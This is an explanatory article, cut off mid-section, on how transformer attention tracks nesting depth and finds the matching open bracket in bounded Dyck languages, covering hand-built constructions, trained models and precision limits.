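# How Attention Tracks Nested Brackets: Built and Learned Mechanisms for Dyck Languages of Bounded Depth

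## What is a bounded Dyck language, and what must a network track to process it?

A Dyck language is a set of strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type, and the pairs nest without crossing. It is named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck. Arithmetic expressions and computer programs follow the same rule, and the clauses of a sentence follow it more loosely. Dyck languages are useful to researchers who study neural networks because a few lines of code can work out how deep the nesting is at any point in a string and which bracket has to close next. Researchers can then compare these correct answers with what they find inside the network.

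Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer has no built-in stack, the last-in, first-out memory that a programmer would use to match brackets. It relies on attention, which computes for each position a weighted average of information from other positions. Some researchers have set the weights of small transformers by hand so that they handle nested brackets. Others have trained transformers on bracket strings and looked for the same mechanisms in the trained networks.

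### Brackets, depth and the stack

Dyck-k is the set of all correctly nested strings over k bracket types, of any length and nested to any depth. A recursive rule generates it: a valid string is either empty or an opening bracket followed by a valid string, the matching closing bracket and another valid string.

With one type of bracket, counting is enough to test whether a string is balanced. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives the two conditions: no prefix contains more closing than opening brackets, and the whole string contains equal numbers of each. With two types, counting each type separately is not enough. The string `( [ ) ]` meets both conditions for round brackets and for square brackets, but its pairs cross.

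The standard way to check that brackets match is to use a stack. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and puts each opening bracket on top of the stack. At each closing bracket, it takes the top bracket off and compares types, rejecting the string if they differ or if the stack was already empty. It accepts the string if the stack is empty at the end. The top of the stack, or stack top, is always the most recent opening bracket that has not yet been closed.

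The depth at position i, written d_i, is the height of the stack after position i:

d_i = (opening brackets up to and including i) − (closing brackets up to and including i)

A short string with three bracket types, `( ) [ { } ]`, is enough to show most of what follows.

| Position | Token | Depth | Stack, bottom to top | Stack top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | `(` | `(` at 1 |
| 2 | `)` | 0 | empty | none |
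| 3 | `[` | 1 | `[` | `[` at 3 |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | `[ {` | `{` at 4 |
| 5 | `}` | 1 | `[` | `[` at 3 |
| 6 | `]` | 0 | empty | none |

Under this definition a closing bracket has a depth one lower than its partner: `[` sits at depth 1 and `]` at depth 0.

The stack top is the latest opening bracket at the current depth. At position 5, the depth is 1 and the stack top is the `[` at position 3. Depth alone does not identify it, because the `(` at position 1 also has depth 1, although it has already closed. Choosing the latest opening bracket regardless of depth would give the `{` at position 4 instead.

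### What a limit on depth changes

*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) introduced Dyck-(k,D), which contains the strings of Dyck-k whose depth never exceeds D. The example string belongs to Dyck-(3,2) but not to Dyck-(3,1), because position 4 reaches depth 2.

Limiting the depth to D makes the language regular, which means that a finite automaton can recognize it. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite set of states that moves between states as it reads each symbol. Dyck-k is not regular because its stack can grow without limit, and no finite set of states can represent every possible stack. (Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that certain idealised transformers also cannot handle unbounded depth.) With D fixed, there are only finitely many stacks, so the automaton can have one state for each. For one bracket type,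 with `a` for the opening bracket and `b` for the closing bracket, *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) gives the expressions `(ab)*` for depth 1 and `(a(ab)*b)*` for depth 2, where the round brackets only group symbols and the star means "repeat any number of times". Each extra level of nesting adds one more layer of repetition.

Finite is not the same as small, though. There is one empty stack, there are k stacks of height one, k² of height two, and so on, so the automaton needs

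1 + k + k² + … + k^D

states, not counting the extra accepting and rejecting states that Hewitt and colleagues add for convenience. For k = 3 and D = 2 that makes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. For k = 20 and D = 10 it makes about 10¹³. With only one bracket type the sum collapses to D + 1, and the state is just the depth.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on the larger of these languages, Dyck-(20,10), using 10,000 sequences. The widest had 135,424 parameters, or roughly one for every eighty million automaton states. The models still chose the right closing bracket at least 98.2 per cent of the time when its partner lay ten or more positions back. A network that size cannot be looking up states in a memorised table, so it has to use the fact that the states are stacks, and that two stacks with the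 same top allow the same closing bracket whatever lies underneath.

Dyck languages matter partly because of a theorem that Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger published in 1959. It concerns context-free languages, which a grammar can generate by rewriting one symbol at a time without regard to its neighbours. Every context-free language can be made from some Dyck language by keeping only the strings that also belong to a suitable regular language, then replacing each bracket with a fixed piece of text, which may be empty.

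The case for limiting the depth of a Dyck language comes from how people use language. In centre-embedding, one clause sits in the middle of another, as in "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". Each subject works like an opening bracket and its verb like the matching closing bracket: the dog chased, the cat killed, the rat ate. On the usual view, English grammar sets no limit on this nesting. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) accepts that view but adds that nesting deeper than three is rare in practice. *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (Karlsson, 2007) analysed 119 multiple centre-embeddings from seven European languages. The maximum depth was three in writing, and multiple embedding was practically absent in speech. Karlsson reports that sentences of the same type as the rat example do not occur at all.

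On that basis, *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) suggests that a depth bound of three is enough for the clause structure of such languages, or four if the main clause also counts as a bracket pair. The bound depends on what is counted. In *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints*, Noji (2016) studied more than twenty treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their grammatical structure marked, and counted embedded phrases as well as clauses. Centre-embedding was again rare across languages. But a parser with a stack of depth three, which could handle 92 per cent of the words in the Arabic data, could parse only 57.6 per cent of the Arabic sentences in full. Nesting in human language therefore seems to be bounded and fairly shallow, but the limit of three holds only for clauses.

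### Judging a string and continuing it

A network can perform two tasks on these strings. In recognition, it takes a complete string and classifies it as in the language or not. In next-token prediction, it takes a prefix and assigns a probability to each possible next token, as language models do.

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, complain that the classical theory of language classes is about recognizers, while many experiments train something else and then draw conclusions about the theory. For Dyck languages, at least, a precise definition of generation connects it to recognition. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, follow Hewitt and colleagues in saying that a model generates a language if, for some threshold ε > 0, every token of every valid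 string gets a probability of at least ε given the tokens before it, and every invalid string contains at least one token below ε. The threshold applies to tokens because the probability of a whole string shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. Checking each token against ε turns any model that meets this definition into a recognizer.

A next-token predictor has to be right only on prefixes that are valid so far, while a recognizer has to detect an error anywhere in the string and pass that information to the position where it gives its answer. But a recognizer may use brackets on both sides of a position, whereas a predictor can use only what came before.

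For next-token prediction, the legal tokens depend on the depth in a simple way.

| Depth after the prefix | Legal next tokens | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any opening bracket, or the end of the string | k + 1 |
| between 0 and D | any opening bracket, or the closing bracket that matches the stack top | k + 1 |
| D | the closing bracket that matches the stack top | 1 |

In the example string with D = 2, the depth after position 4 is 2, so the stack is full and only `}` may follow. After position 5 the depth is back to 1, and the next token may be any of the three opening brackets or `]`. Depth determines whether an opening bracket is legal, whether the string may end, and whether some closing bracket is legal. The only other thing the network needs is the type of the bracket on top of the stack, which determines which closing bracket is legal. A network that tracked depth perfectly but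 had no information about the stack top would have to guess among k closing brackets, and with twenty equally common types it would be right one time in twenty.

This is also why experiments usually score closing brackets. In the sampling scheme that *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* adopts from Hewitt and colleagues, opening a bracket and closing one (or ending the string) are equally likely whenever both are legal, so each opening bracket then has probability 1/(2k). Which opening bracket comes next is unpredictable, but once a closing bracket is due, its type is certain.

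### The parts of a transformer

The mechanisms that researchers have built or found all use the same few components, which this section describes. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many variants.

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. It then adds a positional encoding, a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Attention by itself ignores order, so without a positional encoding or a mask of the kind described below, it could not distinguish `( )` from `) (`. The original transformer used sines and cosines of different frequencies, and many later models learn a separate vector for each position. Yao and colleagues use a single number, i/n, for position i in a string of length n. This encoding is crude, but it allows the network to determine which of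 two brackets came later by comparing two numbers.

An attention head then computes three vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. The score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), divided by the square root of their length. The softmax function turns the scores s_ij into weights,

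a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il),

where l runs over all the visible positions. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and the head's output at position i is the average of the value vectors with these weights. The query and key therefore decide where information comes from, and the value decides what arrives. A layer usually has several heads working side by side.

Soft attention blends information from several positions. If three positions have scores 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all the scores are equal, the head computes a plain average, which is called uniform attention. Hard attention, which is common in proofs, reads only the position with the highest score. Soft attention can come close to this if the scores are far enough apart. For example, multiplying the three scores by ten raises the first weight to 0.99995.

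Hard attention also needs a rule for ties. The head may take the leftmost of the top-scoring positions, take the rightmost, or average them. If a head at position 5 of the example scored opening brackets only on whether they had the right depth, positions 1 and 3 would tie, and only the rightmost rule would select the `[`.

Masking restricts which positions a head can attend to. Future masking, also called causal masking, sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so position i can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Next-token prediction requires this, because otherwise the network could copy the token it is meant to predict. Strict future masking also hides position i from itself. Past masking hides earlier positions instead of later ones and is useful only for recognition.

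A feed-forward layer follows attention. At each position separately, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, sets negative entries to zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds another constant vector. It uses the same weights at every position. The layer can compare two bracket types or test whether the depth has reached D, but only if the vector at that position already contains the necessary information, because only attention moves information between positions.

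In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each attention layer and feed-forward layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Information that one layer writes, such as the depth, stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

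Layer normalization complicates that sum somewhat. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned rescaling and shift. Some models normalize the input to each layer but not the stream itself. Others, including the original transformer, normalize the stream after every addition. Theoretical papers often omit layer normalization for simplicity, but some constructions use it to remove an unwanted scale factor.

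A last linear map turns the final vectors into an answer. For next-token prediction, it produces a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position, and a softmax converts these scores into probabilities. For recognition, it usually produces a single number at one chosen position, and the network accepts the string if that number is above a threshold.

At every position, a next-token predictor for Dyck-(k,D) must track the depth, which is a number between 0 and D, and the stack top, which consists of a position and the bracket type there. It does not have to copy the rest of the stack, because later positions can still attend to the earlier brackets. After position 5 of the example, the depth is 1 and the stack top is position 3, type square.

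## How can attention compute nesting depth?

A program can track depth with a variable that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. A recurrent network such as an LSTM can do much the same, because it carries numbers forward from token to token. A transformer layer has no such running variable, and an attention head can return only a weighted average. But an average is a total divided by a count, so a head can recover the total indirectly.

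### Averaging +1 and −1

Give every opening bracket the value +1 and every closing bracket the value −1, whatever their types. Then set the head's keys to zero. Attention is now uniform, so each of the i visible positions has the weight 1/i, and the output at position i is

(number of opening brackets − number of closing brackets) / i = d_i / i.

For the running example `( ) [ { } ]` this gives:

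| Position | Token | Value | Depth | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | `)` | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | `[` | +1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | `{` | +1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | `}` | −1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 6 | `]` | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Positions 1, 3 and 5 all have depth 1, but the head outputs 1, 1/3 and 1/5 there. The outputs also don't rank positions by depth, since position 4 is deeper than position 1 but has a smaller output.

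### What the average is already good for

Dividing the depth d_i by i preserves whether it is positive, negative or zero, which is all the information a network needs when there is only one bracket type. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, used this fact to build a one-layer network for Dyck-1 with no limit on depth. Each token's vector has two entries, (+1, −1) for an opening bracket and (−1, +1) for a closing one. Uniform attention turns these into (d_i/i, −d_i/i), and the feed-forward layer then sets negative entries to zero. The first entry is then positive only if some bracket is open, and the second is positive only if closing brackets outnumber opening ones.

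The string `( ) ) (` has averages 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The final zero shows that it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the negative value at position 3 shows that the closing bracket there has no opening bracket to match. A recognizer has to check both, so Bhattamishra and colleagues add a further layer that collects the error signals from all positions. Next-token prediction is easier. In Dyck-1, an opening bracket is always legal, a closing bracket is legal if the average is positive, and the string may end if the average is zero.

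The same method extends to several bracket types if each type gets its own pair of entries. But with separate counts, the network also accepts crossed pairs such as `( [ ) ]`, so it handles a looser language, called Shuffle-k.

There is good evidence that small transformers learn this method. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained models on Shuffle-2 to predict which brackets may come next, without positional encodings, and then inspected the smallest model that generalized well. Its attention was uniform. The value vectors for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes, and the attention outputs had a correlation of about 0.99 with depth divided by length. That is a close match to the construction, though on a task that needs nothing except counting. (Researchers have since found averaging of this kind in a model trained on Python code.)

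However, a plain average includes every earlier symbol, even those that no longer matter. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested this with a variant of Dyck-1 that has a reset symbol, which makes everything before it irrelevant. In a one-layer network without positional encodings, the reset symbol makes the same contribution to the final average wherever it appears, so the network cannot separate the brackets before it from those after it. At the lengths used in training, one-layer models with only causal masking got 45.1 per cent of strings right, while two-layer models got all of them right.

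To process Dyck-(1,2), a network must detect when the depth reaches 2, because another opening bracket is then illegal. But in a string that starts `( ( (`, the average is 1 at every position, so it does not reveal the depth. Changing the attention weights does not help, since any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Adding layers does not help either, because each layer also receives identical vectors. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that a transformer with causal masking and no other information about position cannot handle Dyck-(1,D) for any D above 1. The same network can handle Dyck-1, which has no depth limit, even though the bounded language is simpler by the usual measures. This is because Dyck-1 only requires the network to know whether the depth is zero, not how large it is.

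### Turning the average into an angle

To recover the depth, the network must map 1, 1/3 and 1/5 to the same representation. Multiplying by i would do this, but a feed-forward layer of the kind described earlier can compute only piecewise linear functions, so it cannot multiply two of its inputs together. Yang and colleagues give a method for computing products, but it is approximate and requires a curved activation function instead of ReLU.

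Layer normalization, on the other hand, does include a division. Yao and colleagues use this in the first layer of their two-layer network. Suppose that each position holds the number 1/i as well as d_i/i. A linear map can then produce the pair

( (D + 2 − d_i)/i , d_i/i ).

Think of this pair as an arrow in the plane. The position i affects only the arrow's length, while the depth sets its direction. With D = 2, the three positions at depth 1 in the example give (3, 1), (1, 1/3) and (0.6, 0.2). These arrows all point the same way, and scaling each to length 1 turns all three into (0.949, 0.316). In general the result is (cos θ, sin θ), with

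θ(d) = arctan( d / (D + 2 − d) ).

For D = 2 the angles are as follows.

| d | Arrow, multiplied by i | Angle | Unit vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0) | 0° | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 18.4° | (0.949, 0.316) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 45° | (0.707, 0.707) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 71.6° | (0.316, 0.949) |

Depth is encoded as an angle rather than a single number so that a head in the next layer can find an earlier bracket at the same depth. Attention scores are dot products, and the dot product of two single numbers is their product, which is largest for the largest key rather than for an equal one. At position 5 of the example, where the depth is 1, the `[` at depth 1 would score 1 × 1 = 1 and the `{` at depth 2 would score 1 × 2 = 2, so the head would attend more to the wrong bracket. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which here is 1 when the depths are equal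 and less than 1 otherwise. In the table, depth 1 scores 1 with itself, 0.949 with depth 0 and 0.894 with depth 2. Yao and colleagues show that unequal depths always score below 1 − 1/(10D²), so the margin depends on D and not on the length of the string.

Other pairs of numbers would also work. Yang and colleagues look up positions using the query (q, 1) and the key (2j, −j²). The score is q² − (q − j)², which is highest when j equals q. To use this for depth, however, the keys would need to contain the depth and its square without the factor 1/i, and removing that factor is the problem to be solved.

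### The steps in the first layer

The vector at each position starts with a code for the bracket type, an openness bit o (1 for opening, 0 for closing), the position i/n, and two empty slots for the depth. One attention head copies the vector unchanged. A second head attends uniformly, and its value is 2o − 1, which is +1 or −1 as required. The feed-forward part then works in five steps, which Yao and colleagues set out in an appendix:

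1. A linear map writes four numbers, −d_i/i, −(D + 2 − d_i)/i, d_i/i and (D + 2 − d_i)/i, and sets all other entries to zero.
2. Layer normalization subtracts the mean, which is zero because the four numbers form two opposite pairs. It then divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor 1/i and leaves the sine and cosine of the angle, each with a positive and a negative copy and multiplied by a constant.
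3. The activation function sets the negative copies to zero.
4. The residual connection adds back the original vector, which restores the bracket type, openness bit and position that step 1 had dropped.
5. A further feed-forward layer moves the cosine and sine into the slots for depth and clears the working space.

The normalization here sits inside the feed-forward network, directly after the first linear map, which is not its usual place in a transformer. Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary layer normalization acts on everything in the residual stream at once, so unrelated information stored there would change the scale, possibly by a different factor at each position. A linear map must therefore mask out that information before normalization.

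The construction could be a poor guide to real models if networks with its unusual placement of normalization did not train well. Hayakawa and Sato (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, adopted nearly the same design and tested it on ordinary text. They trained 124-million-parameter language models that differed in their normalization and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. On the WikiText-103 dataset, the unusual placement scored 19.17, against 19.11 and 19.44 for the two standard placements and 21.25 with no normalization. On OpenWebText, it was slightly worse than both standard placements. They trained each model only once, so small differences are weak evidence, but the design is clearly trainable.

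Yao and colleagues begin every string with a start token and set its openness bit to 1, as if it were an opening bracket that never closes. Its value is therefore +1, which makes every running total one higher than the depth. An empty stack gives 1 and a full stack gives D + 1, which is why the table above needs its last row. Yao and colleagues do not state this shift explicitly, and elsewhere they use d_i for the plain depth. The shift does not affect comparisons between two positions, because it is the same at both, but a test for whether the depth has reached D must check whether the total has reached D + 1.

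For recognition, the layer must also detect depths that are out of range. Yao and colleagues clip the count so that anything below 0 becomes 0, the legal depths 0 to D become 1 to D + 1, and anything higher becomes D + 2. The angles 0° and 90° then occur only at errors. This works only if an empty stack counts as 0, so the network must first subtract the extra 1 that comes from the start token.

### Where the 1/i comes from

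All of this relies on each position having the number 1/i. Yao and colleagues simply assume it, and suggest that it could come from an additional positional encoding or an additional attention head. The head is easy to build if there is a start token: give the start token the value 1 and every other token the value 0, and attend uniformly. (In the appendix on unbounded depth, every token gets the value 1. That cannot be right, since the average of ones is 1 at every position.)

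Count the start token as position 0, so that position i sees i + 1 tokens. The reference head then outputs 1/(i + 1). If the start token has the value 0 in the depth head, that head outputs d_i/(i + 1). For the running example, the two heads give:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth head | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Reference head | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
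| Ratio | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The ratio equals the depth. Layer normalization does not output this ratio as a number, but the ratio determines the vector's direction, so two positions with the same depth get the same unit vector. The start token also solves the problem with `( ( (`, where the depth head now gives 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 because the tokens it averages are no longer all identical.

Hayakawa and Sato build their whole network on this idea and use no positional encoding at all. Their head gives the start token an attention score of a and every bracket a score of 0. The softmax weights are then e^a/(e^a + i) for the start token and 1/(e^a + i) for each bracket. With the start token and the brackets writing to separate entries, the output is

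( e^a/(e^a + i) , d_i/(e^a + i) ).

The two entries have the same denominator. A simpler form of layer normalization, which does not subtract the mean, removes this denominator and leaves a unit vector at the angle arctan(d_i/e^a). This formula does not contain D, so it works for any depth.

When a is 0, attention is uniform and the angle is arctan(d). Yang and colleagues call this general method of storing a number as a direction a layer-norm hash. Its drawback is that large depths crowd together near 90°. Depths 9 and 10 have a dot product of 0.99994, which would be hard for a later head to distinguish from 1. By comparison, the closest two depths in the encoding of Yao and colleagues with D = 10 have a dot product of 0.996. Giving the start token more attention helps. Setting e^a to 10 lowers the dot product for depths 9 and 10 to 0.9986. So a network of this kind can work without using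 the depth limit, but it works better if a suits the depths that actually occur.

Yang and colleagues show that a positional encoding alternating between −1 and +1 can replace the start token. One uniform head computes the encoding's running averages, which are 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5 and so on once the sign is flipped. Only the first average is above 1/3, so a feed-forward layer can mark the first position, and a second uniform head can then use that position as it would a start token.

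### Why long inputs are hard

In every version, neighbouring depths become harder to tell apart at later positions, because before normalization their values differ by only about 1/i at position i. Depths 3 and 4 give 0.3 and 0.4 at position 10, but 0.003 and 0.004 at position 1,000. A network that stores numbers on a fixed grid needs about 10 bits to separate neighbouring depths at a thousand tokens and about 20 bits at a million. Yao and colleagues therefore allow the precision to grow with the logarithm of the length. Equivalently, Bhattamishra and colleagues say that with r bits, their construction works up to lengths exponential in r.

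Normalization can enlarge these small differences, but it also enlarges errors. The attention must also be very close to uniform. Suppose a balanced string has 1,000 brackets and the head gives each opening bracket one per cent more weight than each closing bracket, which takes a score difference of only 0.01. The output at the end should be 0 but is about 0.005, which at position 1,000 means a depth of 5. At position 10, the same imbalance would shift the depth by only 0.05. A trained network with nearly uniform attention could therefore do very well on short strings but miscount badly on long ones.

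Layer normalization also has a practical limit. Software usually adds a small constant, often 0.00001, to the variance before dividing, to avoid division by zero. Yang and colleagues set this constant to zero in their construction. For the four-number vector from step 1, with D = 2 and depth 1, the variance is 5/i², which falls below 0.00001 after about 700 tokens. Beyond that, the normalized vector still points in the right direction but gets steadily shorter, which shrinks the differences between dot products. The network can delay this by multiplying the numbers by a large factor before normalizing them.

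Even the simple test of whether any bracket is open runs into the problem. A feed-forward layer cannot jump from 0 to 1 at an exact threshold; it needs some room to climb. If it treats everything below 0.01 as roughly zero, it will miss a single open bracket at position 1,000. Yang and colleagues give a version whose threshold scales with the input. Writing x for d_i/i and ReLU for the function that sets negative numbers to zero, the layer computes

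ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/i),

which is 0 if the depth is zero or negative and 1/i if it is at least 1. That is exact at any length, but the answer "yes" is itself only 1/i, and some later step still has to amplify it.

Hayakawa and Sato avoid these difficulties in their proofs by assuming real numbers of unlimited precision. They list this as a limitation and leave open whether the operations would still work in the 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic that practical models use.

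## How can one attention head find the nearest unmatched open bracket?

Once the first layer has stored a depth vector at every position, one more attention head can find the stack top. Yao and colleagues call it the depth-matching head and put it in the second layer of their two-layer network. It works because the stack top is the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth, as the running example illustrated.

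### Why depth and recency pick out the stack top

Suppose the depth at position i is d ≥ 1, and let p be the position of the bracket on top of the stack after i. The stack then holds that bracket and d − 1 others below it. The brackets below can't change while the one at p is on the stack, so the stack also had height d just after the bracket at p was pushed. The depth at p is therefore d.

Because p is still on the stack at position i, every opening bracket after p, up to and including position i, was added above it and has depth at least d + 1. So p is the latest opening bracket at depth d.

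If the depth is 0, no opening bracket qualifies, because every opening bracket leaves the depth at 1 or more. The start token counts as an opening bracket at depth 0, so the head attends to it whenever no bracket is open.

The word "opening" is necessary because at position 5 of `( ) [ { } ]`, the depth is 1 and the latest token at depth 1 is the `}` at that position. The argument doesn't use bracket types, so it also holds for strings with crossed pairs, as long as the depth never falls below zero.

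### The depth-matching score

The head has to combine three conditions in one number. Writing **d**_i for the depth vector at position i and o_j for the openness bit at position j, the score that position i gives to position j is

20D² (**d**_i · **d**_j) + j/n + 2o_j.

This score is the dot product of the query (20D² **d**_i, 1, 2) with the key (**d**_j, j/n, o_j), without the usual division by the square root of their dimension. The value is the whole vector at position j, so the head retrieves the bracket's type along with everything else stored there.

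The first term equals 20D² if the two depths are the same. If they differ, the dot product is below 1 − 1/(10D²), so the term is below 20D² − 2. The openness term adds 2 for an opening bracket and nothing for a closing one. The recency term j/n grows from left to right but never exceeds 1.

These sizes ensure that the latest opening bracket at the right depth scores highest. Every opening bracket at that depth scores at least 20D² + 2. A closing bracket at that depth misses the 2 points for openness, and an opening bracket at the wrong depth loses more than 2 points on the first term. Recency adds at most 1 point, so every other token scores at most 20D² + 1. Recency therefore only breaks ties among opening brackets at the right depth, in favour of the latest.

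The scores below are for position 5 of the example, with D = 2 and n = 6. They are rounded, and the start token counts as position 0 with depth 0.

| j | Token | Depth | 80 (**d**_5 · **d**_j) | j/n | 2o_j | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 75.89 | 0 | 2 | 77.89 |
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 80 | 0.17 | 2 | 82.17 |
| 2 | `)` | 0 | 75.89 | 0.33 | 0 | 76.23 |
| 3 | `[` | 1 | 80 | 0.50 | 2 | **82.50** |
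| 4 | `{` | 2 | 71.55 | 0.67 | 2 | 74.22 |
| 5 | `}` | 1 | 80 | 0.83 | 0 | 80.83 |

The `[` at position 3 wins, as it should. But the `(` at position 1, which closed long ago, is only 0.33 behind.

### Why softmax needs sharper scores

Hard attention would put all its weight on position 3. Ordinary softmax gives position 3 only 52 per cent, with 37 per cent going to position 1 and 10 per cent to position 5. The retrieved type would be a blend of square, round and curly, so it would not reliably indicate the next closing bracket.

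Multiplying all the scores by a constant brings softmax closer to hard attention. To reduce position 1's weight to 1 per cent of the highest-scoring position's, the difference between their scores has to grow from 0.33 to ln 100, or about 4.6, which requires a constant of about 14.

Every term in the score has to grow by the same factor. If the recency term alone were 14 times as large, position 3 would score 89 and position 5 would score 91.67, so the head would attend mainly to position 5, a closing bracket. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang et al.) gives the general rule that a tie-breaking term must be too small to overturn the main comparison.

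The required factor also rises with n. Two opening brackets at the same depth are always at least two positions apart, because a closing bracket has to come between them. The smallest possible difference is therefore 2/n, and holding the next-highest-scoring bracket to 1 per cent of the correct one's weight takes a factor of about 2.3n, which is 14 for six tokens and 2,300 for a thousand. A fixed factor that works on short strings therefore fails on long ones. In a row of 300 pairs `( ) ( ) …`, for example, a factor of 14 would give the correct position less than 5 per cent of the weight at the last opening bracket, because hundreds of earlier brackets at the same depth score almost as high.

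Multiplying the scores by a factor proportional to n is enough, even with that many competing positions. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) prove that if scores drop by at least γ with every step away from the highest-scoring position, in either direction, the output of soft attention differs from that of hard attention by at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value. The depth-matching scores, multiplied by 3n, drop by at least 3 per step, so a retrieved bit that should be 0 or 1 is off by at most 0.2, which a feed-forward layer can round away.

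The general-purpose results require larger factors. For the hard-attention networks in their paper, Yao and colleagues suggest a factor of order n log(nD) and then rounding the attention weights. Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem for any network with average-hard attention, which averages over ties. Their factor is roughly log n divided by the smallest gap between the best score and the next. When they apply the theorem to Dyck-k with no depth limit, they get a factor of order n³ log n.

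A better design probably couldn't avoid the factor by rearranging the scores. Hahn showed that if a soft-attention network has fixed weights, bounded positional encodings and no operation that can magnify small differences without limit, then changing one input symbol changes any output by at most an amount of order 1/n. A network that keeps a fixed gap between "accept" and "reject" at every length must therefore violate one of those conditions. Layer normalization can magnify small differences, as it does in the first layer of this network, but here the small differences are in the attention scores themselves.

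In next-token prediction, the final length n is not yet available, so the network can't use it to compute j/n. It can instead let n be a maximum length fixed in advance, or replace j/n with −1/j, which also increases from left to right. Yang and colleagues show that −1/j works without n, but position i then has to multiply its scores by a factor of order i², because −1/j changes very slowly at later positions.

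Yao and colleagues describe the two-layer network as a soft-attention network, yet they specify a "hard-attention head" for depth matching, because the two layers need different kinds of attention. The first layer must average over all the brackets, which a head that reads a single position cannot do. The second must retrieve one exact vector, and hard attention lets the proof treat the retrieved type as an exact copy. Average-hard attention would work for both layers, because all the scores tie in the first and a single score is highest in the second. Finite precision brings a real network closer to this idealisation, because softmax becomes exactly hard when the factor is large enough for the losing weights to round to zero. Whether training produces such heads is a separate empirical question.

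### From the stack top to the legal next tokens

After attention, position i holds its own depth vector and a copy of the vector at the stack top. The feed-forward layer can compute the legal next tokens from these two vectors alone.

To determine whether an opening bracket is allowed, the network compares the sine in the depth vector with the sine for depth D. Sines of different depths differ by at least a constant multiple of 1/D², regardless of the string's length, so a few ReLU units can test whether the two are equal. Yao and colleagues also forbid an opening bracket when the maximum length would leave too little room to close every open bracket.

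For the closing brackets, the layer copies the stack top's type, written as a string of bits, and sets all the bits to zero if the stack is empty. Copying a bit only when a condition holds is a logical AND, which ReLU(a + b − 1) computes for bits a and b. The layer then appends the complement of the type, with every bit flipped.

The last linear map compares this result with a stored code for each token. For a closing bracket, the map counts the bits in the bracket's code that match the retrieved type. A dot product can count these matches because the complement is included; without it, shared zeros would add nothing. For an opening bracket, the map outputs the full number of bits if opening is legal and 0 if not.

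Take the codes 01 for round, 10 for square and 11 for curly. Yao and colleagues describe output rows only for the 2k brackets, but the code 00 can stand for the end of the string, since 00 is also what the layer writes for an empty stack. (This requires an extra bit only if k is a power of two.) The scores in the running example are then:

| Next token | After position 4 (full stack, top `{`) | After position 5 (top `[`) | After position 6 (empty stack) |
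|---|---|---|---|
| any opening bracket | 0 | **2** | **2** |
| `)` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `]` | 1 | **2** | 1 |
| `}` | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| end | 0 | 1 | **2** |

Every legal token gets 2 and every illegal token gets 1 or less. The same holds for any k, with the number of bits in place of 2.

However, the definition of generation requires a single threshold ε for all prefixes, and a lead of 1 is not always enough to meet it. With 15 bracket types and four-bit codes, each of the 16 legal tokens at a half-full stack gets a probability of about 5.4 per cent. At a full stack, an illegal closing bracket whose code differs from the correct one in one bit gets about 9.7 per cent, so no single threshold can admit those legal tokens and exclude this illegal one. Multiplying the final scores by a large enough constant fixes this. The constant depends on k but, unlike the factor in the attention head, not on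 n.

### Checking that a closing bracket matches

In recognition, the network has to check each closing bracket against the opening bracket it closes, which is no longer the stack top once the closing bracket has been read. At position 5 of the example, the `}` closes the `{` at position 4, leaving the `[` at position 3 as the stack top. The matching opening bracket was the stack top one step earlier, so the head has to match the previous depth, d_(i−1), which for a closing bracket is d_i + 1.

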